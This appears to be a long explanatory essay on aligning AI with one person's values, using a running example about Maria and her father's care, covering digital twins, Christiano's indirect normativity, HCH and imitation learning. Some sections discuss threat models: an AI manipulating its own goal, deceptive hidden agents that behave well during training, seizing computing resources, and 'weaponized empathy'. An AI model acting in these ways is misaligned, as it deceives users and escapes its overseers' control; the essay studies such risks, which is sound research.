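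An AI doesn't have to refer every hard choice to a person. Wang gives the example of choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona for a holiday, where picking arbitrarily is fine. Sometimes there is no time to ask, as when a self-driving car chooses a path from moment to moment.

### One choice, several reasons

Whenever the agency has offered Maria two carers, both have been punctual and she has chosen the warmer one. One model of her scores a carer's warmth out of 10 and subtracts a point for each time the carer is late in a week. Another rules out anyone who is late more than twice a week and picks the warmest of the rest. Both fit every choice she has made. Then the agency offers her a carer who scores 9 for warmth but is late three times a week, and one who scores 5 and is never late. The first model predicts that Maria will choose the warmer carer, by 6 points to 5, while the second rules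 that carer out.

Keswani and colleagues point out that researchers often assume, without checking, that people use weighted sums like the first model's. When researchers interviewed people about their decisions, many described rules with thresholds. A perfect twin would choose the right carer, but developers can only test a twin on a limited number of cases. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx calls a broader version of this the "value generalization problem": people care about much more than they can show through their actions, so an AI has to predict the rest from a small sample.

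A person's reasons matter even when a model predicts their answers correctly. Keswani and colleagues describe a hiring manager who says she values a range of educational backgrounds but consistently favours graduates of elite universities. A perfect model of her choices would do the same. They suggest showing her the conflict and asking whether to change the model or the decision, but say there is little evidence on how best to do this.

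An AI might also give a person's reasons without acting on them. Keswani and colleagues cite evidence that the reasoning language models write out often differs from the computation that produces their answers. A twin could therefore explain a refusal by mentioning Maria's promise even if the promise didn't affect its decision.

Keswani and colleagues surveyed 150 Americans to find out whether people want AI that reasons as they do. The survey described three equally accurate systems. The first couldn't explain its decisions. The second and third explained theirs accurately, but the second reasoned in an unfamiliar way and the third reasoned like "a thoughtful, informed person". A statistically significant majority preferred the third system in 5 of 16 areas, including moral dilemmas, bail and military targeting. People were least likely to have a preference about weather forecasts and scheduling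 meetings.

These results give only limited support for modelling individuals, because a thoughtful, informed person may reason quite differently from the participant. The wording also described the second system's reasoning as "foreign", which may have put people off. Questions about self-driving cars and kidney allocation give more direct evidence. Just over a quarter of participants rated it essential that the AI decide as they would with enough time and information, and another quarter rated it very desirable.

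The match may not need to be exact. In a study that Keswani and colleagues cite, military medics would delegate to colleagues who accepted more or less personal risk than they did, within professional limits. But medics who ignored group membership when choosing whom to treat were often unwilling to delegate to someone who favoured their own group.

Critics reply that trust should depend on how well a system performs, not on how it reaches its decisions. Keswani and colleagues agree that accuracy is among the most important criteria, but argue that some people won't hand over high-stakes decisions to a system whose reasoning is alien to them. They also see no reason in principle why an AI that reasons like its user should be less accurate.

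### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude from problems like these that an AI system shouldn't aim to satisfy preferences at all. They argue that preferences have no authority of their own because they derive from values and reasons. Preferences also change with time and context, and sometimes a person has none. An instruction to satisfy Maria's preferences therefore doesn't specify which ones, and any rule for choosing has to come from something other than her preferences.

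They think developers already use such rules without saying so. The people who compare chatbot replies during training usually judge which one is more helpful or less harmful, and don't report what they want for their own lives. Their choices are evidence about a standard for good replies. For a general-purpose assistant, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose making the standard explicit as the ideal of a good assistant, with society deciding collectively what this involves. They suggest that a good assistant would:

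- admit what it doesn't know about a person's preferences, and avoid carrying them over from one context to another without good reason;
- recognise hard choices, and help the person make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best;
- respect the values behind a request and leave them room to change, without manipulating them;
- respect other people, and refuse to harm them directly.

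*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) takes up this critique and adds that common training methods use preferences collected at a single point in time, which stay fixed while users and the world change.

Someone who thinks preferences are the right target can reply that the AI should aim at Maria's reflective preferences. This corrects for her mistaken picture of the home, and perhaps for the effects of wording. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept it as a partial solution, but they object that people sometimes change their values without becoming better informed, for example through drift, a deliberate decision or adaptation to bad circumstances. If a year of living with her father made Maria care less about her career, neither the earlier nor the later Maria would be better informed about what matters.

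The preference theorist can also ask what gives the norms their authority. If it is people's agreement, the norms look a lot like preferences about how assistants should behave. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could answer that people can give each other reasons for a norm, while a bare preference needs none. The norms also leave Maria's problem partly unsolved. They rule out deciding for her, but they don't specify what the assistant should do if she hasn't answered by noon.

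### Asking people about their values

A system can ask people about their values directly instead of inferring them from choices. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) used a chatbot to interview people about what an AI should consider when answering a particular question, such as one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion and wants advice.

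"What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?" follows the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining values as criteria people use in choosing that aren't merely instrumental. Suppose someone is picking a restaurant where she can reconnect with an old friend. Being open is only a practical requirement, but allowing for an intimate conversation reflects something she values. The paper's interview produces a "values card" that states such criteria concretely. For a question about how an AI should advise a girl considering an abortion, one participant's criteria included whether the AI could encourage her to make her own choice without imposing another agenda. This gives the AI much more guidance than the word "freedom" does.

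Participants then judged which of two cards was wiser in a given context. Their judgements form a "moral graph", in which each link runs from one card to another that people consider wiser. In a trial with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive questions, 89.1% felt the process represented them well, and 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if others hadn't voted their value the wisest. The values of women who had sought abortion advice often ranked at the top, although nobody had labelled these women experts.

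Those figures measure satisfaction with the process and don't show that the cards correctly describe how people decide. Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model on the graph for future work. They wanted a shared standard, so an assistant for Maria would use only the interview from their method. A card written from her interview might list two considerations, whether her father can keep his routines and whether he can be among people who know him. The assistant could apply these to the room, the flat or a kind of care nobody has mentioned yet.

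People can misreport their reasons, although Keswani and colleagues cite research suggesting that self-reports are more accurate than many other sources. The interview may also shape the values it records. Participants said they left with a better idea of what was important to them. They may have discovered values they already held, or they may have formed values during the conversation.

Yun and colleagues tested whether an AI could work out people's values from ordinary conversation. Twenty people texted a chatbot for a month, averaging 159 exchanges each. They then sat for two-hour interviews, where they examined replies the AI had written as them, its explanations of the values it attributed to them, and a map of the topics and concerns it had found in their messages. The researchers also compared the AI's predictions with each person's answers to a 57-item questionnaire on Schwartz's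 values.

The predictions agreed moderately with the questionnaires overall, but the AI overestimated how much people valued self-direction and underestimated how much they valued tradition. Participants liked seeing themselves from the outside and noticing new connections. They objected when the AI read too much into the particular things they had said, missed cultural nuances or relied on stereotypes. It sometimes drew conclusions from little evidence. In one case, part of its reason for concluding that a user hadn't voted was that they had complained of being bored at work on election day. When the AI wrote as them, participants most readily accepted replies that matched both what they would have said and how strongly they would have said it.

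By the end, 13 of the 20 were convinced that AI can understand human values. That is a small group, and their being convinced doesn't show that the AI was accurate. Yun and colleagues treat the result as a warning about "weaponized empathy", in which an AI uses its apparent understanding of someone to mislead them. An AI could also do harm by mistake. If Maria's assistant underestimated how much tradition matters to her, it could persuade her that it understood her and still give too little weight to her promise.

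## Simulating what a person would conclude after long reflection

If Maria's answers depend on how a question is worded and on mistaken beliefs about care homes, her assistant could aim instead at what she would conclude after years of careful thought. She won't have done that thinking by noon on Wednesday, but the assistant's goal could be defined as whatever a simulation of her would conclude after thinking for that long. This is a form of indirect normativity, since nobody has to write down the goal itself.

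### Christiano's 2012 definition

Christiano set out a precise version in April 2012 and introduced it to other researchers in a shorter post, *Formalizing value extrapolation*. He reasoned that people under threat of catastrophe should concentrate on surviving and leave the philosophy to someone with more time, and that this person could be hypothetical. The definition has four parts.

1. **The person.** Researchers collect data on one volunteer's brain, for instance by neuroimaging. *H* is the mathematical model of the brain that a brute-force search through possible models would find to explain the data. Nobody has to carry out the search, because the definition only needs to fix what it would find.
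2. **The environment.** The simulated person sits at a terminal connected to *T*, an idealised computer with unlimited time and memory. A version of the programming language Python with no memory limit would do.
3. **The deliberation.** The person thinks for as long as they like. They can write programs that create pleasant surroundings, emulate colleagues or simulate whole worlds like Earth. A program that never finishes would hang the terminal. *T* could stop anything that runs for more than a million years, say, but Christiano eventually wants the person to be able to run programs of any length, so complete protection is impossible.
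4. **The output.** The process returns a single number, *U*, and the AI acts to make it as large as possible.

In the last step of Christiano's version, the person can write a program that simulates Earth, including the AI, and calculates a score from what happens in the simulation. The real AI's choices affect the score because the simulated AI makes the same choices. Several readers misread this step and assumed that the person would output a utility function, a rule for scoring possible worlds.

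No real computer could run this process. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), an essay critical of the proposal, compares *U* to the number of primes below 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰. That number has an exact definition, but nobody can count that far. Mathematicians can still estimate it well with the prime number theorem, and Christiano expected an AI to form beliefs about *U* in a similar way. People can already tell that torture would almost certainly rank as bad under *U*. An AI able to follow the same reasoning would avoid torture without simulating the deliberation.

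Suppose Maria's assistant has a goal of this kind, based on a simulation of her. It estimates a 60% chance that she would want the care home room after long reflection. The home also offers to hold the room for another week for a fee. The scores below are invented.

| Action | Score if she would want the room | Score if she wouldn't | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the room | 10 | −20 | −2.0 |
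| Refuse it | −5 | 8 | 0.2 |
| Pay to hold it for a week | 8 | 6 | 7.2 |

The assistant pays the fee because keeping both options open does fairly well whatever she would conclude. If the chance were 95%, it would take the room, which would then score 8.5, compared with 7.9 for waiting.

### Other ways to define the reflection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed *coherent extrapolated volition* in 2004. The AI works out what humanity, rather than one person, would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be, and it acts where those wishes agree. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* argues that this is better than Christiano's proposal because it doesn't make one person a "philosopher-sovereign". That advantage matters less for an assistant serving only Maria, but the assistant could still require agreement, acting only where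 the different ways she might reflect lead to the same conclusion.

In another variant, the person judges actions rather than whole possible worlds. An *approval-directed agent* takes the action its overseer would rate most highly after considering it at length. Arbital defines *U′(a)* as how good someone would judge the action *a* to be after idealised reflection. To judge whole possible worlds, Maria might have to think for so long that she became a very different person, whereas actions are closer to everyday life. Designers also don't have to decide in advance how the AI should reason about the consequences of its choices. The reflecting person still has to understand those consequences, but only as well as the AI does, because the AI can't take into account consequences it can't foresee.

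HCH ("humans consulting HCH") replaces one very long deliberation with many short ones. A person answers a question with help from a machine that answers any question she asks it by imitating what she would say if she had the same machine. Maria, asked about the room, could ask copies of herself "Would my father settle there?" and "How much harm is the lost sleep doing me?", and they could ask further copies questions of their own. In *Humans consulting HCH*, Christiano calls this the best precisely specified model so far of a person's enlightened judgement.

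*Implementing our considered judgment* describes a close relative of HCH. Let *J* be a function that takes a question and returns an answer. Let *Rᴶ* be the answers a person gives after a few days' work on each question, during which she can consult *J* as often as she likes. *J* is her considered judgement if

*J* = *Rᴶ*

so that further work with *J*'s help changes nothing. To find out whether White can win a game of chess, she would list White's moves and ask *J* whether White wins after each one. If *J* is right about those positions, her answer is right too. A mathematical result, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, guarantees that at least one such *J* exists if answers can be random.

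This method doesn't guarantee good answers. In principle, *J* could answer every question with the same text, one that persuades any reader to write it out again. According to the essay, this extreme is unlikely, but milder versions will probably be a danger when someone searches through enormous numbers of possible answers. The person also needs some minimum ability. A four-year-old with perfect access to her own considered judgement would still play terrible chess, because she wouldn't know what to ask. Adults may have enough ability, since they think to ask how to approach a problem, but nobody has shown this.

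A powerful predictor could approximate *J*. It would answer most questions by predicting what the person would say, and the person would work through about 1% herself to provide new training data. If the training questions are random strings, nearly all are nonsense, so the predictor could be right 99.999% of the time yet still get every question that matters wrong. The essay proposes having the predictor generate training questions like those that actually come up.

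Later schemes base the definition on real events. In question-answer counterfactual intervals (QACI), a person receives a question and later records an answer, and the AI's goal depends on what they would have answered to a different question. This avoids building a separate model of the person's brain, but requires mathematics to locate the episode in the world and change only the question. Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, present a version that they believe has most of the critical details. Orthogonal, the organisation where they did this work, considers QACI its best candidate for a formal goal and hopes to design an AI that could pursue any such goal.

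The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, moved the deliberation into the real world in its 2021 report on getting AI systems to reveal what they know. Maria today leaves the judgement to Maria next week, who leaves it to a later Maria, and so on, while the AI keeps them all safe. The AI has to predict what people in these possible futures would want. This is closer to the predictions it already needs to make than predicting the output of an imaginary computer. The decision researcher Wei Dai objected that some of the futures might be too improbable or unfamiliar for the AI to predict well. Christiano replied that he wanted to rely on people very similar to those who will actually exist. A future Maria might also realise that an earlier choice was a mistake but keep quiet, because reporting it would lead the AI to choose a different future, in which she would never exist. Christiano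 had no clear answer to this problem.

In a related proposal, Christiano suggested a formula that would penalise an AI for interfering with the person's thinking. In each short period, the person estimates what fraction of her values, *ℓ*, she lost by becoming who she now is. Once she is much wiser, she gives the outcome a final score *V* between 0 and 1. The AI's utility is

*U* = (1 − *ℓ₁*)(1 − *ℓ₂*) … (1 − *ℓₙ*) · *V*

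If Maria lost 0.1% a day, the product of the daily terms after a year would be 0.69. If the AI replaced her with an obedient copy one afternoon, that day's term would be zero, and the product would stay at zero whatever happened later. The formula works only if the assessment can detect any tampering the AI could carry out.

### Madness, drift and the order of arguments

One reader of the 2012 proposal imagined kidnapping Christiano, locking him in a box for life, and asking him a moral question with an obvious answer. After ten years he might be mentally ill, or give the wrong answer out of spite, and a simulation of his brain would do the same. Christiano replied that someone with unlimited computing power would probably begin by creating pleasant surroundings and a community to work with.

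That reply makes the simulated person's task harder. Someone who controls everything around them could give themselves endless pleasure and never return to the question. They would also have to organise the community and keep both their own values and its members' values from drifting. One commenter thought this was far too hard for one person. Christiano conceded that the situation would change people's values. Anyone who found an infinitely powerful computer would realise that they were hypothetical, and might change their mind about how much hypothetical people matter.

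The simulated person may also be selfish. If Maria's values include her own comfort, her simulation could direct the AI to look after the simulation instead of her. Long deliberation wouldn't correct this if selfishness really is part of what she values. HCH reduces the risk of boredom and madness, because no copy has to work for more than a few days, but it doesn't obviously help with selfishness.

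Early choices could also determine the conclusion. Suppose simulated Maria starts with the record of her father's falls, decides that safety comes first, and surrounds herself with nurses and engineers. If she had started with his old letters, she might have recreated her family and spent a century discussing promises. Both versions could reason carefully at every step and still disagree.

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* considers the optimistic reply that people might reach the right values from any starting point, given enough time. It describes this as possible but too uncertain to bet the future on. *Implementing our considered judgment* suggests a safeguard, which is to repeat checks in different ways and see whether the results agree. This would reveal whether the order matters. If it does, the designers still need a rule for choosing between the conclusions, and simulated Marias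 who disagree about the room may also disagree about the rule.

### Can the AI influence its own goal?

Wei Dai pointed out that an AI might influence the hypothetical person even though the two can't communicate. Suppose the person simulates the AI to find out what it would do with various goals. Knowing this, the AI could adopt a policy of behaving well only if it gets a goal that is easy to satisfy. If the person predicts this policy and gives it such a goal, the AI has changed its own goal. Dai once considered this a strong argument against indirect normativity in general.

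Another commenter replied that the simulated person should refuse to listen. The AI cannot bargain if the deliberation takes no input and nobody in it runs the AI. Simulating this AI would be dangerous for the same reason as simulating any other AI whose goals nobody trusts. Dai agreed that this was a good point. But Christiano wanted the simulated people to be able to watch the AI reason about them so that they could control its behaviour in detail, which means they would have to learn when it was safe to watch.

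Outsiders might attempt something similar through blackmail. A reply to *An argument against indirect normativity* concedes that blackmail could let a distant attacker take control of an AI, but argues that many other designs face the same threat. The threat is therefore a reason to solve blackmail, but only a weak reason to specify goals differently.

### Errors that grow during the deliberation

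A definition can pick out the wrong thing before any deliberation starts. Christiano (2011) warned in *Hazards for formal specifications* that if the model of a person is the shortest program that fits the data, that program might describe the whole universe. If the universe follows simple deterministic laws, such a description could be shorter than a description of one brain. The program would fit the data but wouldn't isolate the person who is supposed to do the reflecting.

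Designers would also have to choose what to include in the simulation. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* gives the example of hunger, which makes its author less charitable. That is a reason to leave hunger out, but people who had never been hungry might have less sympathy for those who are. Each of these seemingly technical choices affects the moral conclusion, and centuries of simulated thought could magnify the effect. Goodhart's law suggests that an AI optimising hard for even a slightly wrong conclusion could end up far from what the person would have wanted.

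The size of the problem depends on whether the simulated person corrects errors faster than they arise. Suppose each step of reasoning has a 1% chance of departing from what Maria would think, and no departure is ever corrected. After 100 steps, the chance that the simulation has not departed from her thinking is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. *Implementing our considered judgment* is optimistic that a careful person with unlimited time could check each step, and compares this to computing on unreliable hardware. It also acknowledges that checking can introduce errors. If the model of Maria misrepresents her values, the simulated Maria may not notice anything to correct.

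Researchers can test language models on much shorter deliberations, and the results so far are not encouraging. The models in the HugAgent study had trouble predicting changes of opinion, and the digital twins of 1,052 Americans reacted too strongly to experimental treatments. Neither study simulated a long deliberation, but a twin that overreacts to a single piece of information is a poor starting point for a simulation that would give it thousands.

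### Reasoning about a computation nobody can run

Christiano's argument about torture assumes that an AI can work out what people can work out about *U*. One reader disputed this by replacing the brain data in the definition with a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the data. No practical method can recover the data from the hash, but an unlimited search could, so the definition still picks out the same *U*. People who know where the hash came from would still expect *U* to condemn torture, but an AI that had only the formal definition couldn't reach that conclusion.

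One reply was that the AI could notice how well humans predict each other and copy their methods or ask them. The critic doubted that an AI with modest computing power could build a usable model of a human, and didn't see what it could ask, since nobody knows how to define "torture" formally. By the time of the 2021 report, Christiano accepted that an AI capable of gaining power might not be able to reason about the 2012 definition, which was one of his reasons for replacing that definition.

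An AI that doesn't yet know its goal might also do damage while working it out. To calculate *U* more precisely, it could take over all the computers it can reach, or convert much of the world into new ones. Defenders replied that an AI clever enough to do this could probably infer that the simulated people would object. If it couldn't, no one would be left to benefit by the time it had calculated *U*. Simulating the deliberation in detail might harm the simulated people, if they can suffer.

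Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, argued in an exchange with Christiano that exact predictions of a very long deliberation may be infeasible, and that it is hard to define a valid approximate prediction without first specifying the goal in some other way. Christiano answered that the AI doesn't need to predict the result. It can maximise the expected value of *U(a)* given its uncertainty, as Maria's assistant did when it paid to hold the room. This removes the need to define a good approximation, but the AI's decisions then depend on its probabilities. The assistant waits at 60% and takes the room at 95%, and it can never check either figure against the finished deliberation.

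### Inferring the conclusion from behaviour

Kosoy hoped to avoid simulating deliberation. She would instead look for the utility function that best explains a person's behaviour, allowing for limited thinking time and mistaken beliefs. In her example, a patient is initially 90% confident that homeopathy works. The patient takes the homeopathic pill when there is no time to think, but chooses the conventional one after working out what the evidence implies. Both choices make sense for someone who wants to recover, so the AI would infer this goal and recommend the conventional pill.

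Christiano replied with the example of a committee whose members want different things and haven't yet agreed on a compromise. Their past decisions don't contain the compromise, so an observer could find it only by working out how they would deliberate and following that deliberation to its end. He suspected that individuals are similar, with competing motives and preferences about their own preferences that could develop in different ways. Kosoy argued that a good enough inference method would recover the results of long deliberation without anyone having to describe its setting, though she came to think that hypothetical deliberation might be a workable way to define preferences over actions.

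Christiano's objection is convincing where the person hasn't settled what she wants, as with Maria and the room. Another critic of Kosoy's plan pointed out that researchers can test short-term predictions of what people do, but get no feedback on whether they have extracted someone's values correctly. This favours predicting a person's conclusions over extracting her values when the deliberation is short. But nobody can test a prediction of what Maria would conclude after a thousand years, so Christiano's proposal has the same weakness for long deliberations.

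*Extrapolating values without outsourcing* objects that Christiano leaves all the difficult work to the simulated people. It proposes that living researchers identify the procedure by which humans make decisions, improve it by its own standards, and give an AI the resulting values. Before building the AI, they would have to solve the philosophical problems that Christiano wanted to postpone.

### Whether the living person should accept the verdict

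Suppose the assistant somehow learns that a simulated Maria, after a thousand years of thought, would move her father into the home. But the living Maria still feels bound by her promise.

One reason to accept the verdict is that the simulation started with Maria's values and has since had much more time and information. *Whose expected value?* discusses Ideal Reflection, the principle that a person's expected values should match her best guess of an ideal agent's expected values. If Maria believes the ideal agent's estimates are better than hers, keeping her own seems unreasonable. The principle is most persuasive for quantities such as her father's chance of another serious fall, but it is less clear that it applies to how much a promise should count.

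The opposing view is that predicting what Maria would decide doesn't show what she ought to do. She could develop into many different people, and would have to decide which of them to treat as an authority. She might prefer to become someone who keeps promises, and that choice would be partly up to her now. In *Constructivism and Wise Judgment*, the philosopher Tiberius holds that correct judgements about what we have most reason to do are the result of a process that we can follow and that matters to us because of our practical concerns. On this view, a conclusion reached through a thousand years of thought that Maria can't follow has less authority over her than one she could have reached herself.

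The assistant could show Maria the considerations that changed her simulation's conclusion and let her judge them. If the main one was that her father was happier among people his own age, she could test it by taking him to visit the home. A long philosophical argument would be harder for her to judge. *Implementing our considered judgment* warns that a search through many possible answers can turn up one that is very persuasive but not accurate, and Maria might have no way to tell whether the argument was one of these.

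## Imitating a person closely enough to act for them

A system might learn to think and act as Maria does today, and then handle her affairs faster than she could, even though nobody can simulate a thousand years of her reflection. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* makes the strongest case for this plan. Its author, Wyeth, begins with what he calls an existence proof that a more capable agent can be aligned to a less capable one. If someone scanned a person's brain and ran an emulation of it at high speed, the emulation would get far more done than the person, and in some cases it would still want what she wants. Wyeth hypothesizes that emulation is essentially the only way to achieve such alignment.

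The hypothesis is that an emulation would be enough for alignment (sufficiency) and that nothing else would work (necessity). Wyeth gives a weak and a strong version of each claim.

| | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | A typical emulation cares at least a little about its original. | Near-perfect alignment is possible, with the emulation serving the original's wishes and giving its own welfare no special weight. |
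| Necessity | For a typical person, it is very hard in practice to build a smarter aligned agent without an emulation of her at its core. | It is impossible to build a perfectly aligned successor that is not an emulation. |

### Whether a copy would care about its original

Wyeth is confident of weak sufficiency. He expects that an emulation of a psychologically normal person, given a comfortable virtual home, would protect its original and try to improve her life if it became the most powerful agent in the world. But he allows that an emulation might go insane if it ran 10,000 times faster than everything around it, or might try to take over its original's life if it had to work constantly for no reward.

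An assistant has to put Maria first, so caring a little is not enough. Whether her emulation would put her first depends on how *indexical* her values are, or how far they refer to her in particular. Maria wants her father to be safe, and her emulation could share that wish without conflict. But she also wants to be the one who sits with him on Sundays, and her emulation would start out with the same wish even though only Maria has a body. Wyeth thinks some people are sentimental enough that their emulations would serve them in nearly all circumstances, while others are not, so he believes strong sufficiency holds approximately for some humans. He is more confident in necessity, since no law of nature forces anyone to cooperate with a copy.

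### Whether anything less than a copy would do

People often act well for each other without emulating each other, which seems to count against necessity. Wyeth considers parents, friends and altruists.

Parents are more capable than their small children and care about them deeply. Wyeth replies that much of the apparent alignment comes from parents shaping their children's values, and from children wanting their parents' approval. An AI that changed Maria's values to suit itself would hardly count as aligned to her. Wyeth's reply explains some of the agreement between parents and children, but a parent's care for a feverish baby doesn't depend on having shaped the baby's values.

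He cites friendship as support for his view, because he thinks the closeness of a friendship is essentially how detailed the friends' mental simulations of each other are. But the detail could be a result of caring, since people pay attention to those they like. It is also possible to model someone in detail without being their friend, as a good con artist does with a victim.

Wyeth concedes most on the example of altruists. Two people who care only about reducing suffering everywhere could be roughly aligned without modelling each other. He accepts this as a potential counterexample, but suspects that each would build a slightly different ideal world. The example doesn't help Maria, who cares about one old man more than about others.

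Maria acts for her father every day without anything like an emulation of him, and mostly gets it right. But her success may depend on a shortcut. *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, a page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that people predict each other by using their own brains as templates, which works because human brains share a basic structure. An AI would have to learn from scratch what Maria knows about her father by being human. It plausibly needs a much more detailed model of him than she does, but this doesn't show that the model has to be an emulation.

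One commenter on the essay objected that any powerful, goal-seeking program would model the people it deals with, whether or not it was aligned with them. Wyeth answered that the claim of necessity was about how the program uses the model. A program could model Maria to get round her, while an aligned one would make the model central to its decisions.

### Learning to act as she does

Without a brain scan, the route to an emulation is *imitation learning*, which trains a system to predict and reproduce what a person does. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, developers collect pairs of a situation *x* and the action *a\** that the person took in it. They then look for the parameters *θ* of a policy *π_θ* that make the average error as small as possible, which *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (2026) writes as

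*θ* = arg min E[*L*(*x*, *a\**, *π_θ*)]

Here *L* measures how far the policy's output is from the person's action, and E is the average over the recorded pairs.

Unlike inverse reinforcement learning, imitation doesn't require separating Maria's goals from her mistakes, so it doesn't matter that her behaviour fits many combinations of the two. But an imitator copies both, so a faithful imitator of Maria would order cake two days after resolving to give it up.

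Wyeth doubts that fine-tuning a large language model on someone's data would produce an emulation that works in new situations. He expects even less from prompting, which is how researchers make most digital twins, and proposes a different procedure.

1. Start with an untrained network. If the other precautions fail, the result probably won't start off much smarter than a person.
2. Record what Maria perceives and does, together with rich data from her brain and body.
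3. Train the network to predict her next action from all of this. At first that is easy, because the network can simply detect a choice that her brain has already made.
4. Supply older and older brain data. If the latest reading is a second old, say, the network has to work out the last moments of her thinking. If it is an hour old, the network has to reproduce an hour of thought.
5. When the network predicts her well without fresh readings, let it act by doing what it predicts she would do.

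The brain data are there because predicting a person is harder than simulating her. Suppose Maria would accept the later visit with probability 0.6. One run of a simulation produces a yes or a no, just as she would. But developers score a learner on the probability it assigns to her actual choice, so it does best by assigning 0.6 to yes, which a simulation would need many runs to estimate. The learner may therefore find another way to predict her, which might not behave like Maria in new situations. If a reading of her brain nearly determines her answer, one run is enough, and training is less likely to favour a method other than simulation.

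Wyeth later added a note about what he sees as the biggest obstacle, which is that the data may miss something that affects Maria's decision. If her brother calls between the last reading and her decision, the network has to predict the call too, and so has to model much more than Maria. Training would need a very carefully constructed environment in which the data cover everything that reaches her. Wyeth does not know how hard that would be, and the procedure is a sketch that has not been tested experimentally.

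### Whether a good mimic would be dangerous

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, puts more emphasis on the difference between being a person and predicting one. Anyone can make up nonsense words, but a system would need an extraordinary understanding of Maria to give a 20% chance to the exact word she was about to invent. Such a system could also imitate her convincingly, including her errors, without being prone to those errors itself. *If Anyone Builds It* compares it to an actress who learns to predict every drunk in a bar without getting drunk herself, since that would spoil her predictions. On this view, a successful imitator of Maria could be quite unlike her.

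A character in *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a fictional dialogue about this dispute, asks why the bar analogy wouldn't also show that a system can predict the answers to modular arithmetic without doing any arithmetic. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) argues that people, too, are predictors at one level of description, since brains predict what their senses will report next. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay likewise objected that it establishes the training task but not what the trained system turns out to be. The bar analogy is also about predicting many different people, as language models do. A network that only has to predict Maria has less need of an actress's ability to play anyone.

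An inner actress would matter most if she had plans of her own. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue that an advanced imitator would very probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and then accepted extinction would be an extremely poor imitation and easy to tell from a person, but an advanced imitator should imitate people well. Cohen and Hutter also answer six opposing arguments, including one they attribute to a 2008 essay by Yudkowsky, which the table sets out.

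| Step in the argument | Cohen and Hutter's answer |
|---|---|
| Imitating a person means predicting what she would do. | They don't dispute this. |
| Very good prediction requires decisions about what to attend to and think about. | They don't dispute this. |
| These decisions must serve a goal, which is accurate prediction. | They don't dispute this. |
| The best way to achieve most goals is to take control of humanity first and use all its resources. | This is most plausible for long-term goals, and making one prediction is a short-term goal. |
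| The part of the system that directs attention will realise this and take control. | It would have no reason to think that its choices affect the outside world. |

Cohen and Hutter's last answer depends on how the part that directs attention models the effects of its choices. In one model, its choices only change a calculation, which ends when the prediction comes out. In another, they change the state of a computer on Earth, and through it the world. Both models fit its experience, because computers are built so that a calculation in progress has no outside effects. Cohen and Hutter argue that it will adopt the simpler model, which covers only the calculation.

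They argue that being able to predict people doesn't give a system all the knowledge it needs to plan. Such a system may have to know about Earth, including the computer it runs on, but that knowledge covers only what the system actually does. To plan, it would also need to know what would happen if it chose differently, which requires an extra connection between its possible choices and one particular machine.

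This reply is less convincing for an assistant that keeps learning from Maria while it acts for her. Its past outputs have changed what she did next, and its training data includes those changes. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, warn of self-fulfilling predictions, such as an election forecast that influences the vote. Similarly, Maria might be easier to predict if the assistant kept her days the same.

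Yudkowsky also argues that a system able to simulate people planning must contain a planner, which will discover the advantages of taking control. Cohen and Hutter answer that human planning is fairly good but a bit lazy, so imitating it doesn't require ruthless optimisation. More fundamentally, a planner inside the imitator only produces a plan, so it could work out which emails would get a factory built without sending them.

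They also consider a hidden agent that imitates people perfectly during training, so that training does not change it, and then pursues its own goals afterwards. During training, such an agent would only have to approve the output of the part that imitates people. Because this takes no intelligence, they expect training to gradually remove the agent and put the computing capacity to better use. They admit that this argument is not conclusive, because it depends on how developers build the network.

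Wyeth takes a position between the two sides. He accepts that imitation is harder than simulation and suspects that imitation learning with massive neural networks is unsafe by default. But he isn't convinced that an inner optimiser would have long-term aims beyond prediction, and he believes that some safe method of imitation exists. He sees getting an imitator to behave properly in new situations as a fairly conventional machine learning problem.

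An imitator might be unsafe even without a hidden agent. Bengio and colleagues note that a system that only imitated human goals and ways of thinking could still become superhuman by running many copies that exchange information quickly. Such a system could be a serious danger if it had ordinary human self-preservation or moral flaws. This weakens Cohen and Hutter's appeal to history, since nobody in the past had thousands of copies of themselves.

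### Situations outside the record

Suppose an imitator makes one mistake in every 1,000 decisions in the kinds of situation Maria gets into. If it stayed in those situations, it would average 0.1 mistakes over 100 decisions. But a mistake can lead somewhere she would never have gone, such as a quarrel with the care agency, where the record offers no guidance. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) cites an earlier result in which the limit on errors grows with the square of the number of decisions, which here allows up to 10 mistakes. Earlier guarantees also assumed that the world restarts after each attempt, but Maria can't restart her dealings with the agency.

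The proposed remedy is an imitator that keeps several models of a person and asks her when the models disagree. In an invented example, two models that both fit Maria's record predict how she will respond to a letter about her father's care that is unlike any she has received before. If their predictions differ, the imitator asks Maria.

| | Accept the new terms | Pay more | Cancel the care | Ask Maria |
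|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 30% | 0% | |
| Model B | 50% | 45% | 5% | |
| Ordinary imitator (average) | 60% | 37.5% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Cautious imitator (minimum) | 50% | 30% | 0% | 20% |

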